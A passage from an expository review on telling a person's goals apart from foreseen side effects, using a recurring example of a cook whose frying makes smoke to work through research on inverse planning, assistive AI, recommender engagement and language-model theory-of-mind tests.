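The hypothesis that she wants both and doesn't know soon becomes improbable, because such a cook would be burning toast. The hypothesis that she wants both and does know predicts frying better than any other, so it becomes more probable every week relative to the true hypothesis, "dinner only". "Wants both" overtakes "dinner only" at the seventh fried dinner, as it did when the observer began with a 10 to 1 prior against the extra goal. Only 10% of the initial probability for "wants both" belongs to a cook who knows, and since the rest becomes negligible, this has about the same effect as that prior.

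After watching the cook fry ten dinners, the observer also raises the probability that she knows about the smoke from 10% to about 78%. A cook who wants only dinner fries just as often whether or not she knows, so her frying is no evidence of knowledge. The whole increase comes from the observer's growing but unfounded suspicion that she likes smoke.

Even this is too optimistic for most kitchens, because a cook standing at the hob would see the smoke the first time. If she learns about it on the first Friday, her ignorance can explain only that dinner, and "wants both" overtakes at the fourth fried dinner.

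The observer needs evidence about the cook's belief that doesn't come from the frying itself. The vent is one example because it determines what she can see, as the building did for the student. If the evidence indicates that she knows about the smoke, the calculation returns to its original form, with 0.98 for "wants both" and 0.70 for "dinner only". Modelling beliefs can't show that a foreseen side effect wasn't a goal, since there is no false belief to find.

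This example also depends a lot on burnt toast. The cook doesn't know that frying causes the smell in the neighbour's washing, and suppose she knows of no other way to cause it. She will then fry with a probability of 0.70 whether or not she would enjoy spoiling the washing, so her behaviour can't show whether she would. But the earlier definition of intention implies that she can't have fried *in order to* spoil it.

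### Working out what someone thinks the controls do

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for inferring the goals of people who are wrong about the effects of their actions. They point out that someone skidding on an icy road may have steered almost perfectly for the road she imagined. The method first uses a person's actions on tasks with known goals to search for the rules of cause and effect that would make those actions nearly optimal. It then holds fixed the rules the person seems to believe and infers the unknown goal of a new task from the person's actions.

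The known tasks provide the outside evidence that the kitchen observer lacked. Suppose everyone knows that the cook wants to avoid smoke for a week because the neighbour has asthma, so smoke is now worth −5 to her. The probability that she fries is about 0.02 if she knows that frying makes smoke and 0.71 if she doesn't. One fried dinner that week therefore favours the hypothesis that she doesn't know by about 44 to 1. The observer can then go back to the ordinary Fridays and count them as evidence that she wants only dinner.

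One known task may not be enough to infer what a person believes about the controls. If she always heads for the same target, her actions fit the belief that every button leads to that target. Reddy and colleagues deal with this by using several tasks, or by assuming that people's beliefs about the controls are fairly accurate.

The researchers tested the method on simulated agents moving around a grid with a badly mistaken idea of the controls. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the agents understood the controls, failed to recover what they wanted. It recovered the rewards accurately when the researchers first estimated how the agents believed the controls worked. Another method, which estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. The researchers connect this with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof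 that it is impossible to separate what people want from how they plan using behaviour alone.

They also ran a study with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often. If we assumed they understood the physics, we would have to conclude that they didn't mind crashing or were very careless. The fitted model suggests instead that they played as if the game ran more slowly than it did, which would make the ship easier to stop.

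The researchers then used this estimate to help players. When a player pressed a key, the program worked out where the player expected the ship to go and chose the thruster that would really take it there. Players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

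This is encouraging, but nobody measured the players' real beliefs, so it doesn't establish that the program had found them. The ship flew about 30% more slowly with assistance, and a slower ship is probably easier for anyone to land. A player with slow reactions might also understand the physics but fly as if the game were slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that people may know the true rules but find them too demanding to plan with.

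The difference affects how we classify the crash. A player who misunderstands gravity doesn't foresee it, but one whose thumbs are too slow might. Crashing isn't the goal in either case. Planning errors and slips also cause unwanted outcomes, and Alanqary and colleagues (2021) built a Bayesian model that allows for both.

### Temptation and false beliefs

A person's choices can mislead an observer even when the person knows exactly what those choices will lead to. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. A program could predict very accurately when she will smoke next and still be wrong about what she values.

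Their model infers a person's desires, beliefs and tendency to give in to temptation. It represents temptation as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an outcome d steps in the future counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

Impatience can make a person seem to mind a side effect less than she does. Suppose the smoke bothers the cook only the next morning, when the stale smell has a disutility of 2 units. With k at 1 and a delay of one step, it counts for only 1 on Friday evening. That cancels the effort she saves by frying, so she fries as often as she bakes. An observer who ignores discounting will conclude that the smell's disutility is 1, half the true figure. This error alone doesn't make a side effect look like a goal.

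Evans and colleagues tested people's inferences with maps of a small town. On one map, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. On another, Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. In the model, Alice is *naive*, because she doesn't foresee that she will give in to temptation, and Beth is *sophisticated*, because she foresees that she would give in if she passed the shop.

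In the first experiment, 120 people saw two earlier trips suggesting a preference for the café and learned that the traveller knew all about the restaurants. They gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second experiment, people had neither piece of information and wrote their own explanations, and false beliefs and plain preferences outranked temptation. Some suggested that Alice didn't know about a closer doughnut shop. Others thought Beth had been heading for a noodle shop on her route and hadn't realised it was closed.

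So people explained the same kind of journey differently depending on what they knew about the traveller's beliefs. The two experiments also asked for answers in different forms, so we can't attribute the whole change to that information, but the model does predict such a change. The three kinds of explanation that people judged best in the second experiment were also the model's top three.

The noodle shop gives the same result as the neighbour's washing. If Beth believes the shop is open, her route is good evidence that she wants noodles. If she doesn't, the model fits her route equally well whether she loves noodles or hates them.

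The last experiment tested whether people assume that someone prefers the option she chooses most often. Fifty people saw a traveller choose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one. The model gave a 59% probability that the traveller preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought she did. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split and is only weak evidence that most people infer a preference for the café. It is better evidence against a rule of counting choices, which would have led everyone to answer "doughnuts". The traveller was a drawing with no real preferences, so there was no correct answer, and Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than agreement with human judges.

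### Beliefs in plan recognition and in language

Plan recognisers usually compute costs from a list of actions' effects that the observer and the person share. Shvo and colleagues (2020) use the name *epistemic plan recognition* for a version that represents the person's beliefs separately.

The earlier kitchen example shows why this could help. On the cost-difference score, the smell of frying in the dining room scored 0.73 as the cook's goal, and dinner scored only 0.50. Both scores came from the observer's list of effects. Suppose the cook has no sense of smell and has never heard that frying fish leaves one. On her own list, no sequence of actions produces the smell, so the recogniser can drop it from the candidates. If she does know about the smell, her list matches the observer's, and the smell still scores 0.73.

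The observer still has to find out what is on the cook's list, and one obvious source is what people say about her. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) studied how people judge statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." Their 100 participants watched a player move through a maze to collect one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and the keys were inside closed boxes. The player knew what was in every box, but the participants didn't.

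Participants rated which gems the player might be after and how likely each statement was to be true. If the player picked up a red key and only the circular gem required one, participants inferred that the circular gem was the goal. If the player also needed a blue key and walked straight past box 1, participants concluded that the player didn't believe it held a blue key.

The model uses a language model to translate each sentence into logic. It then infers which combinations of goal and box contents would explain the player's moves, and adds up the probability of those in which the sentence is true. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. A simpler model assumed that the player always moved physically closer to the gem, so it couldn't recognise fetching a key as a means of reaching it. Its correlations were only 0.17 for goals and, with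 the same starting assumptions, 0.04 for beliefs.

The high figure for beliefs depended partly on the prior. The model fitted best when it gave every statement a 50% chance of being true before the player moved. The figure dropped to 0.86 when the model based its prior on the number of possible key arrangements, which makes "a red key in box 1 or box 2" more likely from the start than "a red key in box 1". People seem to start out undecided about what someone believes, however many ways the belief could be true. In the kitchen example, that would mean starting with a 50% chance that the cook knows about the smoke instead of 10%. The probability of frying if she wants both would then be 0.61, and a fried dinner would favour "dinner only" only slightly, by about 1.1 to 1.

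The experiment is limited as a guide to side effects in two ways. First, the player never held a false belief, so none of the player's actions could have had an unforeseen result. Second, participants judged the statements and could not use them as testimony to work out the goal.

The same method could also favour the opposite conclusion. Suppose an observer who is undecided about what the cook knows asks a flatmate, who is right nine times out of ten. If the flatmate says the cook has no idea that frying makes smoke, the observer arrives at the 90% used above, and the next fried dinner favours "dinner only" by 2.2 to 1. If the flatmate says the cook does know, the next fried dinner favours "wants both" by about 1.3 to 1. When the cook knows about the smoke and merely puts up with it, this second answer is true but moves the observer towards the wrong conclusion.

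## Assistants and recommenders that act on an inferred goal

Mistaking a side effect for a goal does no damage until someone acts on the mistake. Suppose the cook gets a household assistant that can switch on an extractor fan. If she mildly dislikes the smoke, clearing it is worth 0.5 units to her. If she wants the smoke, clearing it costs her 5. Let p be the assistant's estimate of the probability that she wants it. Clearing the smoke pays on average only if

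0.5 × (1 − p) > 5 × p

which means that p has to be below 1 in 11, or about 9%. An assistant that is 90% sure she doesn't want the smoke should therefore leave it alone.

A few Fridays are enough to push the estimate past that threshold. Suppose the assistant considers only two hypotheses: that she wants both dinner and smoke, or that she wants dinner and mildly dislikes smoke. Each fried dinner favours the first by about 1.7 to 1. If the assistant initially gives the first hypothesis a 5% probability and watches before helping, two fried dinners raise that to 13%, and the assistant leaves the fan off. If it starts at 1%, five dinners are enough. A cook who dislikes the smoke then loses 0.5 units every week, and she may never notice, because her kitchen is no smokier than before the assistant came.

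The threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a cook who wants the smoke can switch the fan off again and lose only 1 unit, the threshold rises to 1 in 3. Making help easy to undo may be simpler than making the inference more accurate.

### When asking is worth the interruption

The assistant could also ask. If the cook's answer is reliable, its value depends on what the assistant would have done without it.

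| Probability that she wants the smoke | Best action without asking | Value of a reliable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Clear it | 0.05 |
| 5% | Clear it | 0.25 |
| 9% (1 in 11) | Either | 0.45 |
| 20% | Leave it | 0.40 |
| 50% | Leave it | 0.25 |
| 93% | Leave it | 0.04 |

The answer prevents a serious mistake when the probability is below the threshold, and lets the assistant give help it would otherwise have withheld when the probability is above it. If interrupting the cook does 0.2 units of harm, asking is worthwhile when the probability is between 4% and 60%.

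An assistant that starts out undecided between the two hypotheses reaches 93% confidence in one of them after five fried dinners. If it considers only one evening, it then calculates that it has almost no reason to ask, even if that hypothesis is wrong. But if her tastes are stable, one answer applies to every Friday of the year and is worth about 1.9 units even at 93% confidence, so the assistant should ask once, preferably early.

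### Combining instructions with actions

People often tell an assistant something without being asked. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that uses what a person says and what she does as evidence about the same plan. It assumes that she has worked out a joint plan for herself and the assistant, follows her own part of it, and sometimes mentions a few of the next steps. The calculation is

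P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(her actions | plan) × P(her words | plan)

A language model supplies the last term by estimating how likely someone planning those steps would be to use those words. CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals she might have. If she asks for "the red key" when there are three, it picks the one that fits where she seems to be heading. If it can't tell whether she wants the blue gem or the green one, it unlocks a door that leads to both.

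The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a maze with four gems and 25 in a simulated household. In one household problem, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to work out that she wants three of each.

| Evidence the assistant used | Probability given to the true goal, maze | Probability given to the true goal, household | Length of the resulting plan in the maze, relative to CLIPS |
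|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and instructions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 |

In the maze, inferring the goal from actions alone did little better than guessing, which would give 0.25. The researchers had deliberately varied how much the actions revealed, so this result reflects their choice of problems more than behaviour in general. One hundred people who judged the maze problems averaged 0.67, and their judgements about the goal correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93. The plan lengths come from a simulated partner, so we don't know how much CLIPS would help a real one.

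The candidate goals were gems and household tasks, so these results don't show how often CLIPS would mistake a side effect for a goal. An instruction helps with that problem only if people with different goals would give different instructions. "Could you open a window?" is strong evidence that a cook doesn't want smoke, but "Could you pass me a plate?" doesn't help, because a cook might say it whether or not they wanted smoke.

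Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also identify a mistake in earlier models of cooperation. In these models, the assistant treats its own actions as evidence about the joint plan, since the plan covers both partners. An assistant that has done nothing so far would then conclude that the person's goal doesn't require its help.

In the kitchen, the assistant would count its own inaction as evidence that the cook likes smoke. Suppose its model of the joint plan uses the Boltzmann rule, with β at 1, to choose between clearing the smoke and leaving it. The plan would leave the fan off about 38% of the time if she dislikes smoke and 99% of the time if she wants it. Each evening the assistant only watches would then favour "wants smoke" by 2.6 to 1, which is stronger evidence than the frying itself. An assistant that starts with a 1% probability that she wants smoke would give up on clearing it after the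 second Friday instead of the fifth.

CLIPS avoids this by updating only on the person's actions and words, and treating its own actions as something it imposed on the situation. The argument for this is convincing, but the comparisons above don't include a version that makes the mistake, so they don't show how much the correction matters in practice.

CLIPS never asks questions. It chooses each action as if the goal would be certain afterwards, which leaves no reason to gather information. The researchers mention clarifying questions as future work.

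### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

An assistant may arrive after the cook has finished, when there are no actions left to watch. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that a place where people have been living is arranged roughly as they like it. Their algorithm considers many possible sets of preferences. For each set, it adds up the probabilities of all the past behaviour that could have led to the state the assistant finds. It then picks the set that makes this state most probable, after allowing for a prior. Like the kitchen observer, the algorithm assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational and relies on a known model of what their actions do.

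In the main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is intact although she has been walking about the room, so the robot infers that she took care not to break it, and goes around it. The robot did the right thing in four of the five small simulated environments. In the fifth, the vase was far from Alice's route, so the robot could infer nothing about her preferences from the fact that it was intact, and broke it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and avoided breaking it.

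The method works well for things left intact because people have many chances to break them. In the kitchen example, if the robot finds clear air, that favours "mildly dislikes smoke" over "wants both" by nearly 150 to 1, because a cook who wanted smoke would almost certainly have made some. Finding smoke favours "wants both" by only 1.7 to 1, but this weaker inference is the one that goes wrong when the smoke is a side effect.

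Two of the results show mild versions of the error. The algorithm gave carpets a small positive value because most routes to Alice's door crossed one. In another room, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was running. The algorithm inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries, since either preference would explain the missing battery. The robot still behaved correctly in both rooms.

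Shah and colleagues didn't test damage that the person regretted. If Alice had knocked over the vase while moving a sofa, their method would treat the broken pieces as slight evidence that she wanted the vase broken, just as it would treat frying as evidence that a cook wants smoke. The researchers note that the inferred preferences will very probably rate the state the robot finds as the best possible one. A robot that entered a greasy, smoky kitchen would therefore tend to leave it that way, although the cook might be delighted if it cleaned up. A model of mistaken beliefs, such as the one behind Reddy and colleagues' assisted spacecraft landings, could explain some damage as accidental, but it couldn't explain the smoke.

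*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) restates the method, which makes the difficulty easier to see. It treats the state the robot finds as something people chose from all the possible states. This is reasonable for a carpet that nobody has walked on, but not for the smoke from cooking, because the cook chose to make dinner and the smoke was a side effect.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to simulated robots with more complicated movements, and reproduced a skill from a single state. That state came from optimal performance of the skill, so the test didn't involve accidents or regrets.

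Shah and colleagues also suggest that the robot could tell Alice when her instructions conflict with what it has inferred, and ask her about it. This seems the right response to damage in particular, since asking about a broken vase takes little effort and the vase is poor evidence of what she wants.

### Recommenders and the bowl of crisps

Recommendation systems infer what millions of people want from their behaviour, usually without asking them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The guest may love crisps and want more, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

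In their model, each user has a deliberate side and an impulsive side. Every item she views is worth v on average to her deliberate side while she remains interested, and takes time that would otherwise be worth W. After each item, she remains interested with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of catching her impulsive side, in which case she goes on to the next one whether or not she is still interested. The researchers call p the *moreishness* of the content. If she opens the app at all, the averages are

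items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table gives some examples with v at 2 and W at 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |

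A platform that sees only how long people stay can't tell the second and fourth rows apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only how moreish its content is, the content that keeps a user longest leaves her with no net benefit. If the content becomes any more moreish than that, she stops opening the app, and the platform loses one of its most engaged users without warning. This happens even though the platform in the model is trying to make her happy.

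The user's deliberate side knows she will probably stay too long, and she opens the app anyway for the first ten items. The other ten are a foreseen side effect, like the smoke. This description depends on counting the deliberate side's preferences as the person's real ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues openly choose to do. Someone who gave the impulsive side equal standing would say she had two conflicting goals.

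### What people say they want to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares what people engage with to what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter (now X) users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking. For comparison, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

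They rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than the political tweets in the comparison set. The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility to political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm than with tweets in chronological order.

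So engagement was a reasonable guide to what people said they wanted in general, but a poor one for politics. Both differences are small, and the audit doesn't show why any particular person engaged with a tweet.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) suggests a reason. The researchers asked 715 American users of X about their values and measured the values expressed in posts on their feeds. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, however, the algorithm tended to promote ones that expressed values the users ranked lower, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans.

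People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Their replies matched their values much less well, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that went against theirs. People often reply to a post because they disagree with it. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with a post may get more posts of the same kind. Her goal was to rebut the post, and the extra posts are a side effect. If she argues with those too, the algorithm may take her replies as further evidence of what she likes.

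This is a plausible account of how the error could reinforce itself, but Epstein and colleagues say nobody has yet tested it causally. The evidence about replies is also limited, because replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, and the engagement with posts whose values the researchers had labelled came from 149 people.

A platform could avoid the problem if it could tell why someone replied. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to infer people's reasons from the options they passed up. Their system uses a language model to reconstruct what else was on the page when a shopper clicked. It generates several beliefs that might explain the choice, then combines beliefs from many clicks into a written profile. They tested it on records of Amazon shopping sessions from people who had also completed interviews, personality tests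 and surveys. The inferred profiles did at least as well as profiles based on what the shoppers had told researchers, and considering several interpretations was essential for predicting personality.

But the tests measured only how well the profiles predicted things such as shopping attitudes, personality and the shopper's next action, not how often the system gave the wrong reason for a click. A profile can predict well even if some of the reasons are wrong. The system also reconstructs what was on the page, which may include options the shopper never noticed.

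### When the person's answer is wrong too

Platforms could rely more on surveys, which some already use a little. Milli and colleagues tried this by re-ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets according to that person's survey answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all of the change came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A larger pool of tweets might have given a better result, since users may welcome polite opponents if the pool includes some.

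People may also answer carelessly after 20 similar questions, or say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Their answers can depend on when someone asks. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), one of the researchers behind the vase experiment, gives the example of a person who would like to be free of an addiction but, in the moment, gives good ratings to whatever feeds it. She recommends that systems stay uncertain about what people want, but adds that this doesn't help if the feedback is consistently wrong in one direction.

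The kitchen assistant has to weigh a fallible answer against what it has already inferred. Suppose the cook's answers about smoke are right nine times out of ten. If she says she doesn't want it, the odds that she does fall by a factor of nine. The assistant still needs those odds to be below 1 to 10 before it clears the smoke, so her answer is enough only if it previously put the probability that she wants smoke below about 47%. An assistant that started at 5% and reached 53% after watching six fried dinners would leave the smoke even after she said she didn't want it. If she said so again and her mistakes were independent, the assistant would clear it. But someone who gives a wrong answer out of politeness will probably repeat it.

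## Tests of language models on goals and side effects

CLIPS, the assistant that combined a person's actions with her instructions, used a language model only to estimate what someone with a given plan would probably say. Other systems now use language models for much more of the inference. These models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they have much of the background knowledge about fish, smoke and cooks that earlier plan recognisers lacked.

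Researchers use that knowledge in two main ways. They can describe what someone did and ask the model directly what the person wanted. Or they can keep the inverse-planning calculation and use the model to fill in parts that a designer would otherwise write by hand, such as the possible goals, the available actions, or the probability of each action under each goal.

### Predicting what each goal would lead to

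Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, built a hybrid of this kind. A person and a robot use nine coloured pieces to build a small structure together. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and the robot has to work out which picture the person has. It does this in four steps:

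1. It starts with a list of possible pictures and gives each the same probability.
2. For each picture, a language model predicts what a person trying to match it would plausibly do, given the structure so far.
3. The language model compares these predictions with what the person actually did and scores how well they fit.
4. The robot uses the scores as likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

The predictions replace the Boltzmann rule, so the robot doesn't have to calculate the best plan for every picture, which can be very slow.

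Five graduate students tried the system, which ran on a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. The person's goal was one of four pictures, and the average probability of the right one started at 0.25 and rose after each of two updates. The teams needed 5.2 steps on average, compared with 6.4 when the robot didn't infer the person's goal. With only five participants, that difference could easily be due to chance. All four pictures showed a finished structure, so the robot could not mistake an unwanted result for the goal.

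Taken literally, the formulas count early actions more than once. At each update, the language model compares its predictions with everything the person has done so far, and the robot multiplies the result by probabilities that already reflect the earlier actions. In the kitchen example, an observer who updated this way every Friday would count five fried dinners as fifteen (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5). The odds in favour of "wants both" over "wants only dinner" would be about 170 to 1 instead of 5.5 to 1.

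### When a program rewards certainty

Mangalindan and colleagues decided in advance what the robot would try to infer. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, leave that choice to the program as well. A language model proposes which unknowns matter, such as the person's goal or beliefs, suggests a few possible values for each, and discards the implausible ones. It then estimates the probabilities used in Bayes' rule.

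If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM tries adding another unknown or looking further back in the story. It keeps an added unknown only if this improves a score that rises with certainty and falls with complexity. The score measures uncertainty by *entropy*, which is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely.

But an observer can be certain and wrong, for example about a cook who wants only dinner and doesn't know that her frying makes smoke. The table shows what an observer would conclude about her after five fried dinners, using the numbers from the earlier calculation. In the second row, the observer starts with a 90% probability that she doesn't know about the smoke.

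| What the observer's model includes | Wants only dinner | Wants both | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her goal, assuming she knows about the smoke | 15% | 85% | 0.62 bits |
| Her goal and whether she knows about the smoke | 64% | 36% | 0.94 bits |

The second model favours the right answer, but it is less certain and more complicated, so AutoToM would not add the cook's belief if it started with the first model and these probabilities. If 0.62 bits of uncertainty were still too much, it would include earlier Fridays, and every extra fried dinner would make it more confident in the wrong answer. This wouldn't happen if the language model included her belief from the start.

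Zhang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on several theory-of-mind benchmarks, which test how well a system infers what people think and want. Only questions that offer a side effect as a possible answer test whether the system can tell goals from side effects.

### Supplying the options

Language models might be most useful for listing what else a person could have done. In the kitchen calculation, leaving burning toast off the list made smoke seem a likelier goal than dinner.

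Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, combine a language model with an inverse-planning model. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob share a burrito at a food truck. Most people would infer that the two are close, but the inference is weaker if they had money for only one burrito. The language model proposes other actions they could have taken, such as getting a knife to cut the burrito, and scores each action for how well it satisfies their desire for the food, how much effort it takes, and how much intimacy it involves. The inverse-planning model uses these scores to infer what the pair want, how close they are, or how hard the alternatives would have been. Chen and colleagues report that the inverse-planning model captured people's inferences in six experiments with 1,554 participants.

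The model treats awkwardness as a cost:

discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

Here risk is how much the action exposes each person to the other, I is how intimate the pair are, and γ controls how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. The result is never negative, so the model can represent close contact as something Alice and Bob tolerate in order to have lunch, but not as their goal. It therefore can't account for a couple who share a burrito because they enjoy being close. The model avoids mistaking this side effect for a goal only because it leaves that goal out of the possible explanations.

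The language model also receives the question before it proposes alternatives. If the question is whether a cook wants smoke, the model may well suggest burning toast, but if the question is what she wants, it might list only other ways to cook fish.

### Means and side effects in moral dilemmas

The closest thing to a direct test of language models is *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which tested two models from 2023. It uses stories in which an action has one good result and one bad one. In one story, an architect called Noor renovates a park, and residents can't use it for a while. The stories vary in whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the main character causes it or fails to stop someone else from causing it. GPT-4 filled in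 templates to produce 50 scenarios, each with eight versions.

The researchers asked 100 people to rate how far the character intended the bad result, using ten scenarios in which both results were mild.

| Comparison | Difference in intention rating | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is a means rather than a side effect | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.27 |
| Harm is avoidable rather than unavoidable | 0.33 | 0.25 to 0.41 |
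| Character acts rather than fails to act | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.11 |

GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 also gave higher intention ratings when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable. Across individual stories, however, the two models' intention ratings correlated at only 0.30, compared with 0.63 for their ratings of whether the action was permissible. Their intention ratings also matched people's less closely than their permissibility ratings did. The models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating.

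The effect of avoidability makes sense, because if a city order would have closed the park anyway, Noor can't be renovating it in order to close it. The effect of means is harder to interpret because of how the stories are worded. In the "means" version, the renovation deprives residents of the park "as a means to" improve its facilities, but depriving people of a park doesn't improve it. If residents had another park that was just as good, Noor would still renovate this one, so by the removal test, their loss is a side effect in this version too. This may be one reason the difference in people's ratings was small. It also means a model could reproduce the pattern by responding to the phrase "as a means to", without working out what caused what.

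GPT-4 had more obvious trouble writing the stories. It didn't reliably distinguish means from side effects when it had to produce both versions in one response, so the researchers generated each version separately.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models, or any test, in text or video, of whether current models can distinguish a goal from a foreseen side effect based only on what someone did. We therefore don't know how often current models make this error.

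Repeating the dilemmas wouldn't settle the question. They ask about the unwanted outcome, but they also describe the good result the action is supposed to achieve, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

Asking a model about the Friday cook wouldn't settle the question either. A current model would almost certainly answer that she wants dinner, but it could infer that from general knowledge about cooks, without using any evidence about this one. That knowledge is useful, but a test of whether a model also uses the evidence would have to include a cook who switches off the extractor fan because she likes smoke. It should also include unfamiliar tasks, like the one with the rubber band, where general knowledge suggests the wrong goal.

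### Familiar stories about intentional harm

Other researchers have given language models stories like Knobe's about the chairman who harms or helps the environment. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares several models before and after *fine-tuning*, further training that adapts a general model to particular uses. The original models rated harmful and helpful side effects as about equally intentional, but all the fine-tuned versions rated harmful ones as more intentional. People in a similar experiment rated harmful side effects 7.62 on average and helpful ones 4.47.

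The questions in these tests are about the side effect itself, so the unwanted outcome is among the possible answers. But the experiments with people showed that someone can call a harm intentional without thinking it was the goal. A program that is meant to infer a person's goal therefore shouldn't ask a fine-tuned model what the person did "intentionally".

*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) includes Knobe's two original stories in a test of how well language models simulate participants in psychology experiments. A model succeeds if it reproduces the difference between harm and help, so the test rewards agreement with human usage and doesn't check whether the model has identified the chairman's goal. Knobe's experiment is also more than twenty years old and very well known, so a model may have learned the expected answers from descriptions of it. (Ward and colleagues' test, which *Evaluating Language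 Model Character Traits* (2024) turned into larger benchmarks, is about the models' own intentions and not the ones they attribute to people.)

### Inferring goals from recorded movements

Records of movement could make good tests because they don't state a motive and a model is less likely to have seen them before. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a suitable example, in which a language model moved an agent around a grid towards a target. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. An observer who saw only that the agent ended up with the key couldn't tell whether the key was a means to reach the target or served no purpose. The experiment didn't test whether another model could infer the agent's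 goal.

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, test goal inference with a neural network that learns from paths instead of text. Each simulated pedestrian walks to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat or study. From some of a person's earlier trips and the start of the current one, the network infers what she likes, which places she believes are open, and where she is going. Halfway through a walk, its first guess was right 36% of the time, compared with 35% for a Bayesian inverse-planning model and about 4% for random guessing. By the end of the walk, the network was right 56% of the time and the Bayesian model 93%.

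One of the researchers' checks resembles the problem of side effects. A pedestrian heading for one of her five favourite places passes within 50 metres of one of her five least favourite. At the closest point, the researchers check whether the network ranks her real destination above the place she is passing. Both places are on the network's list of possible destinations, so it can choose the wrong one. Overall, it chose correctly more often than two simpler networks, though one of them did nearly as well. The results were mixed across conditions, and each condition included few walks.

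The pedestrian problem is easier than the kitchen problem because the pedestrian's earlier trips show that she rarely goes to the place she is passing. There was smoke on all of the cook's earlier Fridays, so looking at more of them doesn't help.

Doering and colleagues also removed the part of the network that infers beliefs, and the network's accuracy on goals changed by less than one percentage point. No simulated pedestrian wrongly believed that more than five of the 24 places were closed, so their beliefs seldom affected where they went. Still, the result shows that a system can infer goals about equally well with or without a model of beliefs. Conversely, a language model could answer every question about false beliefs correctly and still misjudge the cook who knows about the smoke, because she has no false belief to detect.

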